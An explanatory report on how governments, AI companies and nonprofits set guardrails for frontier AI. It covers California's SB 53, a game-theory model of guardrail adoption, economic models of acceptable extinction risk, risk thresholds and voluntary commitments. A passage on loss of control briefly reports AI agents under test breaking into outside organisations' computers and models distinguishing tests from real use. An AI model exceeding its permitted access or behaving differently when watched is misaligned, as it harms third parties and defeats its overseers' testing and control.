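# How government, industry and nonprofits set guardrails for advanced AI

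## Why government, companies and nonprofits need one another

Guardrails for advanced AI are the rules, tests, controls and agreements meant to keep the risks of developing and using it acceptable. Governments contribute legal authority, AI companies contribute technical knowledge and access to the models, and nonprofits contribute independence. None of them can set these guardrails alone, and most guardrails now in force or under discussion combine their contributions.

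### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model of this kind is software that learns patterns from very large amounts of data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and "general-purpose" means that it can do many sorts of task: write text or computer code, make images, operate a computer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. (Their report is the nearest thing the field has to a common reference, with more than 100 expert contributors and an advisory panel that over 30 countries and international bodies helped to nominate.)

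At that price, only a few companies, known as frontier developers, train such models. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and puts heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (the text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* counts about five to eight companies that meet the test, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

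Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, the loss of critical systems or human extinction. California's SB 53 sets a much lower threshold. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a frontier model could foreseeably contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

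Few people have the laboratory skill to make and spread a dangerous pathogen, but a model that gives expert-level instructions could pass some of that skill to a novice. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out this risk. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a warning from an international group of experts that progress in tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise an attacker needs. It is hard to assess how much protection the difficulty of obtaining and handling the materials still provides.

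The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger. In one competition, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks largely on its own) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. Defenders can use the same skill to find and fix vulnerabilities first, and Bengio and colleagues leave open which side will gain more.

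Loss of control is the most disputed of these dangers. The term covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems they assessed lacked the capabilities for this, but their evidence stops before December 2025, so it doesn't cover the 2026 incidents in which AI agents under test broke into outside organisations' computers. Bengio and colleagues had already noticed that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, so a developer can run its tests properly and still miss a dangerous capability.

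Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, harm may occur before they act.

### What each sector holds and lacks

Only a government can make a company do something it doesn't want to do. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and report any critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours. A democratic government also has a claim to decide on everyone's behalf, because voters can remove it.

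The main thing governments lack is technical knowledge, as SB 53 shows. The law requires developers to describe the thresholds at which they would regard a model as dangerous, but it lets them choose those thresholds. The legislature did set one technical number, 10²⁶ operations, and told a state department to review every year whether the resulting definition still covers the most advanced models. Requiring that review was prudent because models now improve partly by using more computing power while they answer a question, and the statutory count includes only the computing used to train and modify them.

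The federal body responsible for testing models began as the US AI Safety Institute and, after two name changes, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), from the law firm WilmerHale, predicts that the new Congress will ask how recent leadership and staff changes have affected the center's capacity and independence.

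Companies hold nearly everything a regulator would want to examine: the models, the data, the computers and the engineers who understand them best. Nobody outside can examine an unreleased model unless the company allows it or a law requires it. But because companies have a product to sell, they have reasons to keep important information to themselves, and Bengio and colleagues add that the pace of development can push them to put speed ahead of managing risk. There is no established way for anyone else to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before the model is released. California's legislators found in SB 53 that voluntary reporting by developers had been neither consistent nor sufficient across the industry.

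Companies don't have all the answers, though, and researchers still poorly understand the inner workings of the models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, and finds unsettled questions at every one. Some lack scientific consensus, while on others companies have not put the existing consensus into practice. The paper also suggests who is best placed to solve each problem, including regulators, standards bodies, researchers and outside evaluators as well as developers.

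Nonprofits don't sell models or run for office, which can make them acceptable to parties who would not accept one another's drafts. In December 2026 several leading developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed the Dumfries House Principles, a set of ten principles for responsible development. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that a nonprofit, the Ditchley Foundation, drafted them after King Charles III had invited the parties to a meeting in Scotland two months earlier. The foundation could supply a text and a neutral place to negotiate, but it has no power to punish a company that ignores the principles.

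Groups outside the companies are also short of money and access. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) notes that large corporations can pay staff to work full-time on the committees that write technical standards, while public-interest groups mostly cannot. Reading the standards costs money too. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen AI standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), on condition that they share them with no one. ISO is itself a nonprofit, but most of the experts on its committees work for the companies that will adopt the standards, so nonprofit status does not guarantee independence. Outside teams that search models for flaws can notice things a company's own staff miss, but they often have limited access to the model.

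### The technical deficit and the democratic deficit

Hadfield is a scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark works at Anthropic, which any regulation of frontier AI would bind. Readers may want to keep Clark's employer in mind when the pair argue for more private involvement, but their diagnosis is still useful. They find two gaps in how Western governments regulate AI.

The first, the technical deficit, is a lack of detail about how an AI system must perform. Canada's rules on toys, by contrast, are specific. A doll fails if its outer fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. A manufacturer can run that test, but an AI developer has no comparable test for "robust" or "subject to human oversight". Governments hope that standards bodies will fill in the detail, but so far these bodies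 have produced mainly procedures. ISO's standard for managing AI asks a business to adopt a policy, set objectives, assess impacts and keep records, all by reference to objectives the business has chosen. The company is therefore left to decide what the legislature's requirements mean.

China is a partial exception. Its standard for generative AI requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A government can evidently set numerical requirements if it wants to, but Hadfield and Clark caution that the effect on the quality and cost of the systems is unknown. A refusal rate on several hundred questions is also far from a measure of catastrophic risk.

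When governments solve the technical problem by handing it to industry, they create what Hadfield and Clark call a democratic deficit, in which private actors who answer to no electorate make political trade-offs. Hadfield and Clark do not object to all private standards. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private body, developed safety standards for steam boilers, which had been exploding on riverboats, and the goal of preventing explosions needed no vote. But whether a hiring algorithm is fair is a political question, and courts and legislatures settle such questions elsewhere in the economy.

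No constituency favours engineered pandemics, so there is a stronger case for leaving catastrophic risk to engineers, as with boilers. This weakens the argument for public involvement, whose main examples concern discrimination. But a standard for frontier AI also has to specify how small the chance of disaster must be, and how much medicine, research or income people should forgo to make it that small. Citizens disagree about this, and engineers have no special authority to settle it. Hadfield and Clark would have governments set the required outcomes and license private regulators to work out the methods.

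### Why a careful company may still go without

Competition can stop a company from adopting a guardrail even when the company knows exactly which one it needs and wants to adopt it. A small example with invented numbers shows this.

Two developers, A and B, each start with a payoff of 10. Adopting a guardrail lowers a developer's payoff by 1. If only one developer adopts it, that developer loses another 3 to its rival, which gets to market sooner. Each developer without a guardrail adds a 5% chance of a disaster that would take 40 from each of them, an expected loss of 2 each (5% of 40).

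| | B guards | B goes without |
|---|---|---|
| **A guards** | A gets 9, B gets 9 | A gets 4, B gets 11 |
| **A goes without** | A gets 11, B gets 4 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

If B guards, A gets 9 by guarding and 11 by going without. If B goes without, A gets 4 by guarding and 6 by going without. Either way, A gains 2 by dropping the guardrail, because it saves the cost of 1, gains 3 in the competition, and bears only 2 of the added danger. The same reasoning applies to B, so both go without and get 6 each, although each would have gotten 9 if both had guarded.

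Suppose developers now face a penalty for going without guardrails. The expected penalty is its size times the chance of detection, and once this exceeds 2, guarding becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. A fine of 10 with a one-in-four chance of detection gives an expected penalty of 2.5, which is enough, but a one-in-ten chance gives only 1, which is too little to change a developer's choice. If the expected penalty is high enough, both developers guard, neither is fined, and each keeps its 9, so companies have a reason to want a rule that binds their rivals as well. The example also shows that authority is not enough by itself, because a government that cannot tell a guarded model from an unguarded one has a low chance of detection, however large its fines. To raise that chance, it needs access to the models and people able to examine them.

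Each mechanism for guarding AI changes one of these numbers. Fines and the threat of losing a licence create the penalty, while audits and incident reports raise the chance of detection. Testing before release can lower the 5% chance of disaster. Liability to victims raises the 40 that a disaster costs each developer, and if that figure exceeded 80, self-interest alone would lead developers to adopt the guardrail. An agreement that slows both developers shrinks the 3, which has to fall below 1 before adopting the guardrail is the better choice. Shared technical standards can reduce the cost of the guardrail, but in this example a developer would still gain 1 by going without it even if it were free. A voluntary commitment adds the embarrassment of breaking it, which may or may not offset the gain of 2 from going without the guardrail.

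The table simplifies the real situation. There are more than two developers, none of them knows the percentages, and customers may pay extra for a safer product, which would reverse the 3 in the table. Companies that deal with one another for years may also hold back for fear of retaliation. But the table leaves out everyone except the developers, and most victims of a catastrophe would be other people.

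### From 2023 to December 2026

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by leading AI companies. That October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to notify the government and share test results, and in November Britain created its AI Safety Institute. The European Union enacted its AI Act in 2024. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, and California enacted SB 53 that September. On 29 September 2026 the administration presented an executive order and the Accord, a set of voluntary commitments by six companies (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The White House's AI task force adopted a charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month (CNA, *US administration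 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). By 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*) counted three serious bills before Congress that would let the government block dangerous models, but Congress had passed none of them.

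## How to weigh catastrophic risk against benefits

Guardrails take money and staff, delay products and sometimes keep a useful product off the market. Whether a guardrail is worth these drawbacks depends on how much harm it prevents. Economists have standard ways of making this comparison for frequent harms such as road deaths. Human extinction has never happened, so researchers can't estimate its probability from past cases. Several have nevertheless calculated how large a chance of extinction would be worth accepting for the benefits of advanced AI. Their answers range from about 2% to 97%, and a few assumptions about what people value account for most of that range.

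### The break-even risk

Suppose people can adopt a technology that will either make them better off for good or kill everyone. Write u(before) for their well-being without it and u(after) for their well-being if it succeeds, and count being dead as zero. If the chance of extinction is p, adopting the technology yields (1 − p) × u(after) on average. That is better than staying put as long as p is below

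p* = 1 − u(before)/u(after)

The break-even risk, p*, is the highest chance of extinction worth accepting for a given gain. If life afterwards would be twice as good as it is now, p* is 50%.

Doubling a person's income does not make their life twice as good, however. Economists model this with a utility function, which converts consumption (the goods and services a person uses each year) into well-being. The function's curvature, called relative risk aversion (γ), measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as consumption rises. At γ = 1 utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. At γ = 2 each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at γ = 3 a quarter as much.

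Because death counts as zero, the formula also needs a figure for how good life is now. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly 6 times what that person consumes in a year. If consumption c is 1 today, utility is 6 + ln c for γ = 1, 7 − 1/c for γ = 2, and 6.5 − 1/(2c²) for γ = 3, so all three formulas give 6 today.

If AI multiplies consumption by 50, logarithmic utility rises from 6 to 9.91, so p* = 1 − 6/9.91, or about 39%. At γ = 2, utility rises only to 6.98, and p* is about 14%. At γ = 3, utility rises to just under 6.5, and p* is about 8%. These percentages, and the others in the table, are illustrative calculations with Jones's utility functions, not forecasts.

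| AI multiplies consumption by | Break-even risk, γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| 50 | 39% | 14% | 8% |
| infinity | 100% | 14% | 8% |

The three columns are nearly the same for a modest gain. They diverge as the gain grows, because at γ = 2 utility can never exceed 7, however rich people become. A life of unlimited wealth is then only one-sixth better than an average American life today, and doubling consumption gets people halfway there. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so a large enough fortune justifies any gamble short of certain death. Jones finds that implication unappealing and points out that much of economics uses values of γ above 1. If he is right, promises of extreme abundance should carry little weight in decisions about extinction, because the risk worth taking is almost the same whether AI would make people fifty or five thousand times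 richer.

The average also hides a conflict between richer and poorer people. Poorer people have more to gain from extra consumption, so they should accept larger gambles. At γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a break-even risk of 28% for the same fifty-fold gain, twice the figure for the average American. But people cannot choose their own level of extinction risk, because the level that the developers and governments of a few rich countries settle on applies to everyone.

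### Growth against extinction

Jones, an economist at Stanford, built two models of this choice. In the simpler one, AI raises growth to 10% a year, against the 2% that the United States has averaged for 150 years, and each year of using it carries a chance δ of extinction. Society should keep going as long as

δ × v(c) < g

where g is the growth rate and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is the expected loss of life from one more year of AI, and the right side is the extra consumption it brings. The value v starts at 6 and rises as people grow richer, since they have more to lose and less use for further riches.

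If the annual extinction risk δ is 1%, the best time to stop is when v reaches 10. Under logarithmic utility this takes 40 years, during which consumption grows to 55 times its starting level and the total risk of extinction reaches one in three. At γ = 2 it takes four and a half years, consumption rises by 57%, and the total risk is 4%. If δ is 2%, the expected loss exceeds the gain from the first day (2% × 6 is 12%, against growth of 10%), so society should never start. Jones says he made up both values of δ. Nobody can currently tell a 1% annual risk from a 2% one, even though under logarithmic utility the difference determines whether society should use AI for 40 years or not at all.

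In his richer model, people take the risk once, when they adopt AI, and would have 2% growth without it. If AI raises growth to 10%, the break-even risk is 35% when utility is almost logarithmic, 4.9% at γ = 2 and 1.9% at γ = 3. Even if AI delivered infinite consumption overnight, the last two figures would rise only to 7.1% and 2.6%. The table above gives 14% and 8% for infinite consumption because it assumes no growth without AI, and so overstates what people give up by turning AI down.

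### If AI saves lives, or future people count

Medical gains change these results more than economic gains do. Suppose AI also halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With growth at 10%, Jones's break-even risk then rises from 4.9% to 29% at γ = 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% at γ = 3. This is because the model caps the utility from extra consumption but not from extra years of life. Extinction would also take away years of life, so the model weighs years gained directly against years lost.

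Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the break-even risk. If AI brings infinite consumption but no medical gains, a lower discount rate (the rate at which the model shrinks future benefits) cuts the break-even risk from 7.1% to 3.1% at γ = 2, and it falls towards zero as the distant future comes to count almost as much as the present. If AI also halves the death rate, the break-even risk rises above 90%, because future people would live longer too.

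That last result is suspect because it comes almost entirely from the ratio of two effective discount rates, 0.05% with AI and 0.55% without, and both follow from numbers Jones chose for the example. In a simpler version, with a fixed number of births and no discounting, he finds that doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of at most 50%. Both versions also assume that the choice is now or never. If a later and safer AI could supply the same medicine, future generations would lose little by waiting, and the argument for taking the risk on their behalf would mostly disappear. Jones acknowledges that he leaves out delay and investment in safety.

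In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) gets the highest break-even risk. Bostrom is a philosopher who has written for decades about the dangers of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). He counts only the interests of people already alive, and likens developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. These people have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence permanently lowered everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. The break-even formula works with years of life as well as with utility, and 1 − 40/1,400 is 97%. With a gain of only 20 years, it gives 33%.

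The 97% break-even risk depends on valuing a year of life in the thirty-third century as much as next year. Bostrom later discounts future years, at 3% in his middle case. Using that rate and the death rates he assumes in the go-or-stop comparison lowers the break-even risk to about 44%.

Adding up life-years can also favour a plan that is certain to kill most people. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that his probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, the sum favours killing 96% of humanity so that the remaining 4% can live for 1,400 years, because this averages 56 years per person, more than the 40 they would otherwise have. Hardly anyone would vote for that plan. Jones's models also treat a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, but he notes that many people regard the chance of extinction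 as worse, which would justify lower limits on risk.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter predicted that people would quote its calculation in support of speed and leave out its many exclusions. Bostrom does state the exclusions, which include future generations, and says his analysis does not by itself support any policy. The paper may be most useful for showing how much the case for accepting high risk depends on a single unproven claim, that AI will abolish ageing.

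### How much to spend on reducing the risk

All these calculations take the risk as given, but money can reduce it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks what share of national income should go to doing so. He starts from the value of about $10 million that US agencies already place on an average American life when setting safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of income per head (about $85,000). During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up roughly 4% of a year's income when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

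A willingness to pay says nothing about whether the money would help. In Jones's formula, where s is the share of income spent on protection,

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With deliberately low values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 years of consumption for the value of remaining life, the product of the three is 1.8%.

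His more generous central case assumes that the risk is 1% over ten years, that at most half of it can be removed, and that spending a full year's income would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of income every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If only a fifth of the risk is removable, the best share falls to 5.9%. These figures cover only people now alive. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the 15.8% to 29.5%.

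Since nobody knows the true values, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best share averaged 8.1% of income. It was zero in about a third of the runs, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it, and at least 1%, or some $850 per American per year, in 65%. Each simulation assumes society knows the true values, so the 8.1% is an average of best shares chosen with that knowledge, but a real government has to choose one share without it. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford, that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

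The weakest part of the calculation is the estimate of how much safety a billion dollars buys. Decades of practice support the value placed on a life, and surveys offer at least some guide to the risk, but no comparable evidence exists for the effectiveness of spending. If a billion dollars buys very little safety, it may be best to start with small grants to find out what works before anyone spends on the scale of a pandemic response.

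Jones's result removes the common objection that concern about extinction makes sense only to people who care about trillions of unborn descendants. Shulman and Thornley make the same point more generally in *Longtermism's Limited Role*. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. An argument based on the far future would also require extreme sacrifices from people alive now, which a democratic government could not impose.

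### Irreversible damage and slow adoption

Extinction is the extreme case of damage that nobody can undo, but a society can also survive a disaster and be stuck with its cause. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study that situation. Each sector of their economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot go back. (Their own example is schools, which may be unable to give up language models even after it becomes clear that students learn less.)

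Leaving out a term for how well the new technology suits each sector, their rule is that a sector should switch when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1) × Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the output of the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. μ is the believed probability that a disaster is coming at all, λ is its yearly rate of arrival if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector will be unable to switch back. d is the damage per unit of output, and ρ is the discount rate. The left side is the extra output from switching today. The right side is the chance that disaster strikes and the sector cannot switch back, multiplied by everything the sector would then lose.

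As time passes without a disaster, the estimated chance that one is coming (μ) falls, and more sectors switch to the new technology. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, a 50% chance of a sector being trapped in the new technology, and damage of one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance falls to about 8%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, but longer, almost 60 years, if it grows at 3.8%.

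Counterintuitively, a better technology should therefore spread more slowly. The last term of the rule divides the damage by ρ − g_N, the discount rate minus the growth rate. With a discount rate of 4%, this multiplies the damage by about 71 when growth is 2.6%, and by 500 when it is 3.8%. Faster progress makes the technology more harmful in the wrong hands, while a few years' delay loses little of the benefit when it will keep compounding for generations. The effect is this large partly because 3.8% is just below the discount rate. If damage is small relative to output, the direction reverses, and faster growth means adoption should be faster, though still in steps.

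In this model, private firms switch to the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also switch in the wrong order. Flooding social media with disinformation could be profitable for the platforms but terrible for a democracy, so the most harmful use might come first. A tax on using the technology corrects both problems if the government can set it separately for each sector, equal to the expected damage that firms ignore. A uniform tax delays every sector but cannot change the order. Where tailored taxes are impractical, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-damage sectors use the technology freely and the government bars it from the most dangerous ones until the risk has fallen.

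They assume that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology, and they say that dropping this assumption could justify some early experiments. In their model, society also learns only from whether a disaster happens. Real societies can also learn from near misses, which, if reported, can raise the estimate of danger long before anything irreversible happens.

### When a delay pays

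Suppose a system is ready, and its developer can release it now or in a year. Releasing now brings a year of benefits, B, together with a chance p(now) of a catastrophe that destroys something worth L. Waiting forgoes B but lowers the chance to p(later). The benefits of all later years are roughly the same in both cases and cancel out. Release now is worth B − p(now) × L, and release later is worth −p(later) × L, so the delay pays if

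[p(now) − p(later)] × L > B

that is, if the reduction in risk times the loss exceeds the benefits postponed.

Jones values a remaining life, L, at 180 years of consumption per person. If a year of AI is worth 10% of a year's consumption (B = 0.1), a one-year delay has to cut the risk of extinction by only 0.06 percentage points to be worthwhile. But if AI would also have prevented the deaths of 0.5% of the population that year, B rises to 1, because those lives are worth another 0.9 of a year's consumption per person (0.5% of 180). The delay must then cut the risk by 0.56 points, ten times as much. This somewhat overstates the loss from delay, since most people who die in a given year are old and have fewer than average years left.

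Whether to delay releasing a system depends much more on how fast the risk is falling than on how high it is. A 30% risk that nobody knows how to reduce may be a reason never to release the system, but it is not a reason to release it next year instead of today. People who call for a delay should therefore explain how the risk would fall during it.

Bostrom works out the best delay for people now alive. If the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence, the best time to wait is

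t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With his death rates and a starting risk of 20%, the formula gives no delay if safety research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, about eight months if it removes 10%, two and a half years if it removes 50%, and just over one year if it removes 90%. Waiting accomplishes little when progress is very slow, and when progress is very fast the job is soon done. In the 10% case, people would still launch at a risk of almost 19%. The formula contains no discounting and inherits the assumption of 1,400-year lives, so anyone who doubts that prize should wait longer.

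Bostrom expects safety research to move fastest just after a powerful system exists, when researchers can study the system itself. He therefore favours quick progress up to that point and then a pause of months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His reasoning about research is plausible, but the plan calls for restraint when the commercial and military temptation to deploy is greatest. Bostrom himself notes that the leading developer is a few months ahead of its rivals. A pause can also drive work into secret programmes or less careful countries.

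If the goal is the survival of humanity as a whole, only other threats to the species count against waiting, and ordinary deaths do not. Even so, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a 2021 essay by Binder, concludes that accepting an extinction risk of a few percent could be rational. Binder adds that selfish decision-makers who value their own survival should be willing to accept even larger risks. Better safety techniques might then lead them to launch sooner, which would undo part of the safety gain.

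### Risk thresholds

Developers and officials cannot rerun these calculations for every model, so they need a rule for when to act. A risk threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which a developer or government must act, for example by adding safeguards, notifying an authority or stopping. A complete threshold specifies both how bad the outcome is and the highest probability allowed. California's SB 53 specifies the severity but sets no maximum probability.

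Academics have been more willing to name probabilities. Jones's figures for γ of 2 or 3, without medical gains, imply a limit on extinction risk of about 2% to 7%. Binder's essay suggests a limit of a few percent, and Bostrom's simplest model allows a risk of up to 97%. Bostrom also cites people who think even a one-in-ten chance of annihilation would justify an indefinite moratorium, and Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a global ban because they regard disaster as almost certain. None of these numbers was designed as a legal limit, and using one that way would be a mistake.

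A break-even risk is the most that society should accept from all advanced AI development combined. Suppose that limit is 1%, and five developers each release two models a year for ten years. Each of the 100 releases can then carry a risk of only about 0.01%. Falling below the break-even point does not make a risk acceptable when a cheap guardrail would lower it further. If a life is valued at $10 million, a measure that reduces the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points is worth $1,000 to each American.

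The same calculation applies to smaller catastrophes and raises fewer philosophical questions. Fifty deaths at $10 million each come to $500 million, so removing a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of such an event is worth $500,000 a year. For an engineered pandemic that kills a million people, the same reduction is worth $10 billion a year. Preventing events that barely qualify as catastrophic under SB 53 cannot by itself justify very expensive guardrails. Most of the value comes from preventing rare, enormous catastrophes, which are also the hardest to estimate.

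Nobody can measure a 0.01% chance of catastrophe in a laboratory, so a threshold often names a capability instead, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen. An evaluator can test for that, at least roughly. But whoever sets the threshold still has to guess how many people would try to misuse the model, how many would succeed and how many victims there would be, even though the threshold doesn't state them.

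### Why the probabilities are disputed

Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded, and the mean was above 10%. This difference in medians suggests that many respondents had no settled number in mind. Researchers still use such figures in policy models. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% by doubling a 10% median from an earlier survey to allow for disasters short of extinction.

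Insurers estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but there are no past cases of superintelligence to count. People have to argue from comparisons and chains of reasoning, and they disagree about both. Being an expert at building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects on the world, and people who forecast extinction never get the feedback that would improve their next forecast.

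Experts can be badly wrong about an unprecedented event, even when the science is far more mature than that of AI. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. AI forecasters should expect larger errors, in either direction, because they have less established science to rely on.

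A government that permits or forbids a model acts as if the risk were below or above some level, even if it dismisses the numbers. It is better to use the numbers to find decisions that remain right when the estimates change. Spending at least 1% of income on safety was right in about two-thirds of Jones's simulations, while running AI for forty years was right only under one curvature and one invented risk. Guardrails that are cheap, easy to reverse or likely to produce information make sense across a wide range of probabilities. Justifying a permanent ban or an unrestricted release requires much more confidence in a particular number.

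### Precaution and permissionless innovation

When estimates of risk and benefit cannot settle a decision, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Under the precautionary principle, the maker of a product that could do severe and irreversible harm must show that the risk is acceptable before releasing it. Under the opposite default, permissionless innovation, anyone may build and release a product without asking, and the law deals with harms as they appear.

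The argument for precaution is that a society that waits can still adopt the technology later, but one that adopts it may be unable to go back. Learning by trial and error also works only if people survive the errors. Acemoglu and Lensman add that firms left to themselves will move too early, so letting them proceed without permission by default favours haste.

The best reply to strict precaution is that people also die while AI is delayed. Bostrom estimates that disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people a day, and each of those deaths is irreversible. A principle that forbids any course with a chance of grave and permanent harm would forbid both building AI and refusing to build it. Precaution therefore has to mean comparing risks and giving extra weight to those that would end the chance to correct mistakes.

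Defenders of permissionless innovation argue that no official can list in advance what people will do with a general-purpose technology, and that regulators hear about the harms they allowed but seldom about the cures they prevented. They also argue that most failures are small, and that users and competitors fix them faster than a committee would have predicted them. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* takes a moderate position. It accepts that the consequences of AI may be hard to reverse, but recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to reveal harms while people can still limit them.

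This works only if the experiment stays small. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can copy them, so nobody can recall them. A pathogen made with a model's help will not stay inside a trial either. For such harms, the experiments have to take place before release and under containment, which is already much of what the precautionary side wants.

For most uses of AI, the case for permissionless innovation is stronger than the case for precaution. A translation tool that makes mistakes does limited damage, and its owner can withdraw it, so requiring prior approval would probably do more harm than it prevented. Precaution is more justified for a system that could help someone start a pandemic, because society can recover from a year's delay but may not recover from the pandemic. Acemoglu and Lensman's sandbox divides the economy along these lines,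 allowing free use where damage is limited and barring use where it isn't. But the same frontier model can translate documents and give advice on pathogens. A rule that sorts by industry doesn't account for this, so precaution has to apply to what a model can do and to the safeguards around it before anyone releases it.

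## Voluntary commitments by AI companies

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make. Presidents Biden and Trump both turned to such promises while Congress passed no general law on frontier AI. A government can obtain them in weeks, and they can address a danger before a legislature has worked out how to define it. But a company that breaks one usually faces little more than bad publicity.

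### From promise to punishment

A government first invites companies to a meeting and agrees on a list of promises with them. The companies have reasons to accept, since the government also buys software and could ask the legislature for stricter rules. They sign in public, usually together, which gives each some assurance that its rivals will take on the same burdens. Journalists, researchers and nonprofits then compare what the companies do with what they promised. If a company falls short, customers, staff and investors may turn against it, and a consumer protection agency may accuse it of deceiving the public.

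Outsiders can check a company's promise only if it is precise and they can see the evidence. In the earlier example of two competing developers, each gained 2 by going without a guardrail. If outsiders notice only one in ten broken promises, the damage to a company's reputation when they do notice must exceed 20, twice what either developer started with, to outweigh that gain.

### The White House in 2023 and Seoul in 2024

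In July 2023 the Biden White House secured eight commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) lists the commitments. The companies promised to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and to bring in outsiders to do the same. They also promised to share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and reward people who report flaws. The remaining commitments were to label AI-made audio and images, publish their models' abilities and limits, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as the early detection of cancer.

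The July text covered only models more powerful overall than any then released, so it left out every product already on the market. The September text changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. Much of the wording was also too vague for anyone to check whether a company had complied. For instance, the companies agreed to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which could mean giving those teams a larger budget, the power to block releases or only new job titles.

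The British and South Korean governments obtained a narrower and more demanding promise at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies from several countries, including China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to state the thresholds at which the company would consider a severe risk intolerable, and how the company would keep risks below them. Each company also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

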